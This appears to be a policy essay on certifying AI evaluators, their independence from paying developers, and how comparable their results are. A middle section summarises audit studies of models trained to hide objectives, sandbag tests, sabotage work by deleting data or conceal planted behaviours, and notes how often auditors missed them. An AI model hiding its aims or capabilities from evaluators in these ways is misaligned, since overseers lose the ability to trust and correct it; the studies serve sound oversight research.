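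An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the Legislature dropped the requirement. Business groups opposing AB 1405 in 2025 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. The California committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do them and by what standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to supply much of that framework.

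Illinois instead requires audits, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requirement guarantees customers for auditing firms, which gives them a reason to hire and train AI auditors now. California's voluntary scheme may not do this. But the first Illinois audits could become the model for later ones before anyone has judged whether they were good. An IVO designation from California would be useful evidence of an auditor's competence in Illinois, but California's criteria are due on the same day the Illinois requirement begins.

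In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. They also say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and that its early decisions will affect how it manages risk for years.

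That warning applies especially to Illinois, where mandatory audits will check companies against promises they wrote themselves. Licensing the auditors alone wouldn't fix this. Even an excellent auditor would have to pass a company that had kept a weak promise, unless the law also required a check on whether the promise was good enough, as the federal draft does.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act |
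|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Discussion draft |
| Must companies hire an evaluator? | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, twice a year |
| Who approves the evaluator? | Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors, without an examination | Nobody | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
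| On what criteria? | Expertise in risks and methods, staff, independence | Disclosure to register, then skill and independence on each audit | "Demonstrated competence" and no financial interest | Qualifications and conflict rules set by the Center |
| Who chooses the method? | Evaluator proposes it and the agency considers it | Auditor, using recognised standards where they exist | Auditor, under "generally accepted auditing standards" | Evaluator, under the Center's standards of practice |
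| Who pays? | Assessed company may pay | Audited company may pay | Developer | Developer hires the evaluator |
| What becomes public? | The agency's criteria | Auditors' registration details | Summary and redacted report | Aggregate findings |
| What if the evaluator fails? | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | No approval to withdraw | Suspension or loss of licence |
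| What if the company fails? | No penalty under this law | No penalty under this law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Referral to the Attorney General or another regulator |

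## Whether competence in AI evaluation can be certified

Illinois law will require AI auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and California will have to decide which applicants have enough expertise to become IVOs. Both laws depend on someone being able to tell a good evaluator from a poor one. According to Fathom, large companies that need an AI evaluator now call one of a handful of well-known ones. Accreditation helps only if accreditors can judge evaluators better than companies can by reputation.

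An accreditor can check an evaluator's qualifications, how it documents its work, or how well it evaluates AI systems whose faults the accreditor already knows. Qualifications and documents are cheap to check but provide only indirect evidence of competence. Testing evaluators on systems with known faults measures competence directly, but it is expensive and still experimental.

### Qualifications

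*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing corporate risk. They thought it unlikely that one person would have all three in depth, so they preferred teams of specialists. This is an argument for accrediting firms rather than certifying individuals, although a small firm could lose its competence when one specialist leaves.

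They agreed much less on the details. Some used "audit" loosely, while others, especially those from finance, wanted to reserve it for work with a precise regulatory meaning. One said the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a certificate earned by testing chatbots is weak evidence that someone can test agents.

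The Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors' skills for the UK government. It found that every auditor needs to know about risks, regulation and the client's industry, and must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit a company's governance need stronger leadership and strategy skills, and people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The government's summary doesn't give the study's size, but the study's findings are close to those of Groves and colleagues.

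Several organisations already certify AI auditors, including BABL AI and ForHumanity. The UK government says the quality of these certificates is hard to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates imply real ability and others just look nice, but that it is hard to know which are which. Experienced evaluators may also see no reason to get a certificate, in which case having one could become a sign of inexperience.

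Interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. A certificate can still screen out people who lack basic knowledge, unless candidates cheat on the exam, as auditors at KPMG and EY did. It can't show whether someone will notice a problem that no course has covered.

### Documented process

The UK government thinks certifying firms' management systems may be the most feasible way to improve their quality in the near term. An assessor would check that a firm has procedures for delivering consistent work and follows them. This would catch disorganised firms and those that keep poor records.

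Many interviewees in *Going pro?* were sceptical of this kind of check. Their main example was ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A similar standard for evaluators could show that a firm tries several prompts before reporting a result, but not whether the prompts were good.

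An evaluator can also follow a required process perfectly and still miss important problems. New York City requires bias audits that compare how often an automated hiring tool selects people from different groups. Some interviewees complained that the audits don't cover accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on such an audit, even though it couldn't identify qualified applicants.

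### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested auditors directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users. For instance, it recommended bottled water too often. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model.

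Three of the four teams found the aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. That team couldn't examine the model's internals either, and could only send it prompts.

The experiment showed that skilled people can find a hidden aim, but it is hard to use as a measure of competence. The fourth team may have been less able than the others, or it may just have had less access. To compare evaluators, an accreditor would have to give them all the same access. It should also state that access on the certificate, because an evaluator who can find a hidden aim in training data may be unable to find one through a chat window alone.

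Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers also used this game to develop it.

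### Later tests

The UK's AI Security Institute set a harder problem, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the evaluators. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours between them to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could retrain the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

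These evaluators were specialists working with one of the best-equipped public institutes in the field. If an accreditor used this game as an entrance examination, every candidate might fail. That result would still be useful, because it would be a good reason not to approve anyone to declare that a model isn't hiding its abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate error rates from a single team and so few models.

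The evaluators' one clear success was restoring the sandbaggers' full performance by retraining them on a single correct answer. This method could let an evaluator measure a model's real ability without first working out whether it was sandbagging. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that developers often don't give outside evaluators the access they would need to retrain a model.

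Anthropic got a much better result on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits identified all five within two hours, working from about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had held with the models. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

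The saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, so catching them would require only basic competence. An accreditor could require every applicant to pass a test about this hard and keep harder tests for evaluators who want to make stronger claims.

An accreditor that needs more test models could start with the 56 in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI agent that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%. The agent had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right, which is lenient for an examination.

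The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An evaluator's score therefore means little unless the reader knows which models the evaluator examined, and two accreditors using different sets of models could easily disagree about who is competent.

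False alarms need as much attention as missed flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and planted one flaw in each of 24, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, working only from the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, so an examination that counted only planted flaws would have given it 96%. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all.

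Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to expect when they wrote it. An accreditor would have to keep that information from candidates. It would also have to decide whose competence it was certifying. If a firm's results come mostly from an AI model it rents, the firm could get better or worse when the supplier updates the model, and the accreditor would then need to retest the firm.

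### From research game to proficiency test

Planted flaws could fill one gap accreditors face with AI, the lack of reference materials. An organiser would train a batch of models, plant flaws in some and keep the answers secret. Every evaluator would get the same access, time and computing budget. Because the organiser knows the answers, it could score missed flaws and false alarms directly, without the consensus value that z-scores often rely on.

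A fair test needs more than five models. Suppose a good evaluator classifies 80% of models correctly and a weak one 60%, and that results on different models are independent. If passing requires classifying all five models correctly, the good evaluator passes only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and the weak one 8% (0.6⁵). With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, the good evaluator passes about 80% of the time and the weak one about 13%.

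At the AI Security Institute's time limits, 20 models would take 960 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic's auditor needed two hours for five models with an automated assistant, so the work could take much less time, at least for easier flaws. The organiser would also need new models for each round, since evaluators would remember the old answers.

The same approach could test elicitation. The sandbagging models in the AI Security Institute's game performed properly when a prompt contained a password, so the organisers knew how much ability each was hiding. If a model scores 30% without its password and 60% with it, an evaluator who gets it to 54% without the password has recovered 24 of the 30 hidden points. Unlike a z-score based on consensus, this score wouldn't penalise the best evaluator. However, Taylor and colleagues think that models locked in this way may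 be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

That doubt applies to planted flaws in general. Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model a little extra training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 such models and found that this training leaves marks in a model's internal activity that simple tools can read. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such marks. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

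Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that used a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a general conversation. When an auditor asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reasons, because it had learned to answer only yes or no. In a separate set of 19 models, a tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A good evaluator could therefore fail an examination because the organiser had built the models badly.

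Wang and colleagues would check every such model for damage and for obvious traces before using it. They also suggest averaging the altered model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

A smaller q, between 0 and 1, makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour, so the organiser has to choose a value at which the behaviour can still be found.

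Natural flaws would make better test items than planted ones, but nobody has a complete list of them. Anthropic says one of its auditing agents found behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many others it missed. Accreditors will probably have to use planted flaws for most of the examination and interpret the results cautiously. Failing to find easy flaws in well-built models would be a good reason to reject an applicant, but finding them would be much weaker evidence that the applicant could find a subtle natural flaw.

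### Would there be enough accredited evaluators?

Even a good examination could create a shortage if few evaluators passed it. The government counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, employing about 12,500 people, but independent evaluators are a small part of that market. *Going pro?* puts the number of specialised AI assurance companies at around 80, and many may never have tested a frontier model. *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, from techUK, also reports a shortage of people who combine technical, legal, ethical and industry skills.

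Accreditation can be quick when a narrow standard exists. BixeLab was accredited about four months after the relevant standard went on sale. Broader schemes take longer. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and many certifiers were still waiting for UKAS accreditation in September 2025. Britain's plan to certify individuals is at an earlier stage. According to techUK's *One year on*, practitioners were still testing the skills framework a year after the government announced the plan.

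The EU's experience with medical devices shows what can go wrong. Private organisations called notified bodies must approve most higher-risk devices before companies can sell them. In 2010 French regulators discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a notified body had approved the company's quality system. The EU passed a stricter law in 2017 and made every notified body apply again. More than 50 had held approval under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the new law when it took effect in May 2021.

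The European Commission counted 8,120 applications from manufacturers under the new law by October 2022, and 1,990 certificates issued by notified bodies. The EU feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed, so it postponed the May 2024 deadline for many existing products to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. The backlog arose partly from a shortage of notified bodies, but also because the law demanded more evidence for each device and many manufacturers applied late.

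A law like Illinois's, which covers only the largest AI developers, might need just a few accredited firms, but a law that covered every hiring tool or medical chatbot could easily produce a queue like Europe's.

Accreditors could ease the shortage by approving evaluators for narrow kinds of work. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. A firm could then be accredited to test models' knowledge of biology before it is able to test agents. But narrow approval alone isn't enough, since the EU already approved notified bodies for particular types of device and still ran short of them.

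Provisional approval would help more in the first years. An accreditor could admit firms that passed a basic planted-flaw test, review their first few reports closely and require them to pass a harder test within, say, two years. But developers might come to depend on these firms, and a government might then extend the approvals of those that failed the harder test, much as the EU extended its deadlines.

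## Whether evaluators stay independent when the developer pays

Even a skilled evaluator may hesitate to report every flaw in a model if the developer decides who gets the next contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new evaluator laws, told the news site CalMatters that evaluators admit this, and described their position this way: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Lost Coast Outpost reprinted the story as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

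A developer usually chooses its own evaluator, pays it, decides what it can see, and decides whether to hire it again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks developers should be able to choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what is most likely to produce useful results. Developers know their own models and release schedules best, but this freedom also lets them pick an undemanding evaluator or a shallow test.

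California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result. That stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still hire another evaluator the next year.

An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. An evaluator is financially independent if it could lose the developer as a client and stay in business. It also needs to choose its own tests and budget, get the access it needs without relying on the developer's goodwill, and publish its findings without the developer's approval. An evaluator can have some of these freedoms and lack others. For example, the UK government funds the AI Security Institute, yet the institute got less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

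The best evidence on what payment does to testers comes from factory pollution and car exhaust.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring certain highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor and could drop it after a year, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*. Nobody checked the quality of the reports. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains that plants, especially the worst polluters, were unlikely to hire an auditor who told the truth.

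Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Nothing changed for 240 of the plants. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random 20% of these audits. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

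Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. False reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new one, according to 3ie, which supported the study. IGC describes the new auditors' reports as statistically equal to the truth. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer hide it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment.

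The researchers chose at random which plants got the new arrangement, so other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. But they simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who rechecked, and they later added the bonus. The 80% fall is therefore evidence for the whole package, not for pooled fees or random assignment of auditors alone.

### Emissions tests in New York

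Drivers in New York State take their cars to licensed stations for an emissions test that the state prescribes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars, and they were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. Science 2.0, a science news site, adds that newly opened stations were also more lenient, and that such practices may have let 39,000 cars in the state pass when they should have failed.

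This study was observational, and stations with many competitors may serve different drivers and cars from stations with few. The lost customers make the researchers' explanation more convincing because they show that strictness could hurt a station's business. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is especially likely when firms can't compete on price.

In both places the testers took prescribed measurements, and many still gave their customers the results those customers wanted. New York's licences didn't remove the incentive to please customers. Testers would have the same incentive if a government standardized an AI test but let developers choose who runs it.

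However, neither study compared a fixed test with an open one, and cheating is easier to prove on a fixed test. A second visit to a smokestack can expose a false reading. But an AI evaluator that spends three days looking for dangerous behaviour when it should have spent ten, and finds nothing, hasn't falsified anything. A second evaluator who does find something would struggle to show that the first was biased rather than unlucky.

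AI developers also have more reason than polluters to want accurate reports. A plant that breaks the law gains little from one, whereas a developer often wants to learn about a flaw while it can still fix it. Private testing before release should therefore be more honest than the Gujarat audits were. There is less reason to expect honesty when the report is public or triggers legal duties. An AI evaluator may also have only three or four possible clients at the frontier, so losing one hurts it far more than losing one driver hurts a garage.

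### Donors, investors and former colleagues

Several of the best-known AI evaluators are nonprofits that rely on donations, which should make them less dependent on developers' fees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the donations often come from people with a stake in the industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about the same structure if the companies were BP and Shell.

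Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to the movement. An investor's money might make an evaluator lenient with a developer, while a donor who fears catastrophe might make it too ready to find danger, and these opposite pressures can't be relied on to cancel out.

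Bak-Coleman's evidence shows ties but doesn't show that they altered any findings. However, Bak-Coleman quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. That test doesn't require proof of bias, so the structure matters even if everyone in it is honest.

### What evaluators ask for

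The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Under this standard, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The evaluator must also have enough technical access to do the evaluation. The AI evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

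In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. One item covers whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or hope to start one soon. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still answer "No" to this item. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for this, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist required.

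AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's rivals from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work. The worry here is more that Goodfire might be too harsh, or that a rival's investment would make OpenAI reluctant to show it much, than that Goodfire would be lenient.

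Other fields have closed these gaps. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American cardiology bodies let experts with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule would suit AI, where the people who know a developer's systems best often used to work for that developer. A former OpenAI employee could help design a test of an OpenAI model, while colleagues without such ties interpreted the results.

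In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. Developers couldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

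The signatories also want each developer to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would work as an informal recheck, since an evaluator that leaves out a serious flaw risks another evaluator reporting it. They also want evaluators to have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can rely on after an unflattering report.

These conditions would help a lot with method, access and publication, but the developer could still choose and pay its evaluators. The signatories ask for secure funding without saying where it would come from. Many of them also lead organisations that could do the embedded work, so they aren't impartial about how much of it there should be.

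### Three levels of access

Developers control access even when somebody else pays. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what information it receives and how long it has. The time varies from none before release to more than 20 working days. They combine access to the model and information about it into three levels:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and gets minimal information about it. This may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
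- **AL2:** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and gets substantial information. This suits a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access to the internals, can retrain the model, and gets comprehensive information. This suits a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation.

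The difference can determine what an evaluator finds. The AI Security Institute's one clear success against models that hid their abilities came from retraining the models, which an evaluator could do only at AL3.

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues want their access levels to fill the gap. Stating the level in a report would help readers see what the evaluator couldn't examine. Requiring a level by law would also stop a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with better access than a critical one. But someone would have to decide whether a new model was a minor update or a step change, and a developer that decided this itself could still keep evaluators at AL1.

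Giving evaluators deeper access puts a developer's secrets at greater risk. An evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. An evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards to mount a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and suggest on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and software that allows analysis without handing over the model. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has also mapped the security risks of outside access, with support from Google.

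Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used secure computation to hide the evaluator's prompts from Google. The collaborators published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of sample data. The technique could protect both developers and evaluators, but these trials were far more limited than a full investigation of a frontier model.

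### Taking the choice away from the developer

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to the average audit fees of large American companies.

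At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy between 16 and 33 level 1 audits. The fund could also pay for the computing time that long investigations need, so that evaluators such as METR wouldn't have to accept it from the company they were examining.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set entry requirements for assessors and approve a range of methods that could change over time. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which is practical because its members have the money. But developers would then help set up the body that chooses their assessors, so the rules on who appoints its board would matter as much as the fee.

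The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something closer to the Gujarat scheme. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal's weak point is that participation is voluntary. Gujarat's plants couldn't leave when they were assigned a strict auditor, but an AI developer could withdraw and hire its own. The clearinghouse would also depend on a government that might have its own reasons to favour or punish a particular developer. The proposal itself warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies.

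### Comparing the remedies

A simple calculation shows how the remedies differ. The cost of a critical report to an evaluator is roughly:

(chance of renewal after a favourable report − chance after a critical one) × value of the renewed contract

If an evaluator's chance of renewal is 90% without criticism and 50% with it, and the contract is worth $1 million, criticizing the developer costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. Random assignment reduces this cost to zero because the developer no longer decides on renewal. Paying evaluators from a pooled fee doesn't reduce it if the developer can still choose whom the pool pays. Pooling could make matters worse, because evaluators with fixed fees can't compete on price and might compete on leniency, as the New York stations seem to have done.

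Rechecks instead make it risky to soften a report. If inspectors recheck 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, and catch every softened report they recheck, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to outweigh the $400,000 gain. If they catch only half, it has to exceed $4 million. Few small evaluators could pay such a fine, but losing permission to work could cost them as much. Inspectors are probably less likely to detect softening in AI investigations than in smokestack tests, so rechecks alone look like a weak remedy unless evaluators keep full logs.

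| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Cost in secrecy | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer can't reward leniency with more work | Gujarat, as part of a package | More evaluators learn each developer's secrets | A poor match, unless the draw is among specialists |
| Pooled fees | No evaluator depends on one developer's payments | Gujarat, as part of a package | The fund's staff may learn about unreleased models | Small, if the fees attract skilled people |
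| Rotation | Limits what an evaluator can earn from one developer | Common in financial audit, but no experiment on AI | A new team learns the secrets each time | High, because replacements are few and must learn the systems |
| Rechecks | A false or careless report becomes risky | Gujarat, as part of a package | A second team needs the logs and often the model | High, because checkers need the evaluators' skills |
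| Right to publish | The developer can't bury a bad result | Individual cases only | Some details need redaction | Small |

Random assignment looks like the most valuable of these, but it needs several evaluators able to do the same job. It mattered little which competent auditor was sent to which of the 473 plants. But perhaps three organisations can investigate whether a frontier model would help make a biological weapon, and a hiring-bias specialist assigned to that job would produce an independent report of little use. Choosing at random from a short list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk would solve this. Even with only two or three names on the list, an evaluator's verdict would no longer affect whether it was hired again, provided the developer had no veto.

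Rotation is a poorer fit because it helps most when an evaluator has many other possible clients who don't mind a reputation for strictness. At the frontier, the next client is another developer that has read the evaluator's last report and may be put off if it was strict.

Assignment and pooled fees also do nothing about job offers. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to please it no matter who pays for the audit. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would address this, but it might drive away people who could earn much more at a developer. A short wait, limited to those who sign the conclusions, would probably drive away fewer.

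A right to publish costs the least, and governments could require it now. But on its own, it can expose an evaluator to the pressure it is meant to relieve, as FTI Consulting's replacement at X suggests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A system that lets evaluators publish anything but lets developers replace them for it would run that risk, because the reports would look independent while the evaluators still had a reason to hold back.

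## How far results from different evaluators can be compared

Suppose two competent evaluators, both free to publish their findings, measure how often the same model completes a simulated cyberattack. One reports 40% and the other 52%. The developer will quote the lower figure, and its critics will quote the higher one. To judge whether the gap is a sign of bias or carelessness, readers need to know how much two sound evaluations of the same model normally differ. AI evaluators have hardly begun to measure this.

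### What the comparison is for

A regulator may need to know whether a system exceeds a legal threshold. A hospital may have to choose between two chatbots, and a developer's safety team may want to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

A single evaluator can answer the hospital's question fairly well even if its scores run low, because they will probably run low for both chatbots. It can also help the safety team if it uses the same method for both tests. If it builds a better harness between the tests, it has to rerun last year's model in the new one to tell how much of any rise came from the model. The regulator compares a single score with a threshold, so an evaluator whose scores run low can put a model under a threshold that it would exceed if someone else tested it.

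### How far apart should two results be?

Testing laboratories answer this by separating two sources of variation. When one laboratory repeats a test, its results scatter a little, with a standard deviation of σ_r (r for repeatability). Laboratories also have habits of their own, so their average results differ from one another, with a standard deviation of σ_L. Together these give the reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R:

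σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Two results from different laboratories should differ by no more than 2.8σ_R about 95% of the time, where σ_R is the standard deviation of results when different laboratories measure the same thing. The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2. The 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% range, and the √2 is needed because the difference between two results varies more than either result does.

To use invented figures, suppose σ_r is 2 percentage points and σ_L is 6. Then σ_R is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3, and the limit is about 18 points. The 12-point gap between 40% and 52% would be within that limit. If a shared protocol cut σ_L to 1, σ_R would be √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, and the limit would fall to about 6 points. The same gap would then suggest a mistake.

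Extra attempts by each evaluator would barely lower the limit in the first case. It would still be about 17 points even if σ_r fell to zero. If a regulator has only one result, the 95% range extends 1.96σ_R on either side of it, which is about 12 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

Published error bars usually leave out σ_L and cover only the chance variation from which questions were asked. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, explains that a score of 83 on 100 questions has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's 87 may not mean that it is better. This holds even if both models answered the same questions. The strongest evidence for the second model would be that it got everything right that the first did, plus four more. But if two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four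 right one time in eight.

### When governments tested the same model

The closest thing to a measurement of σ_L for AI comes from a small exercise in late 2024. The government AI institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. (The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

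On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points. After sharing their code and reading one another's logs, they found that the gap came from differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its output.

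On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the gap came from how much effort went into prompting. Singapore and the UK gave the model basic instructions, while the US institute told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
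| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores was 3.4 points before Singapore's correction and 0.9 afterwards, so the 95% limit fell from about 9.5 points to about 2.4. For SQuAD2.0 the limit is about 13 points. Three institutes are far too few for a firm estimate. But the British and American error bars on SQuAD2.0 were ±0.4 and ±0.3, so chance can't explain the gap of more than 9 points between their scores.

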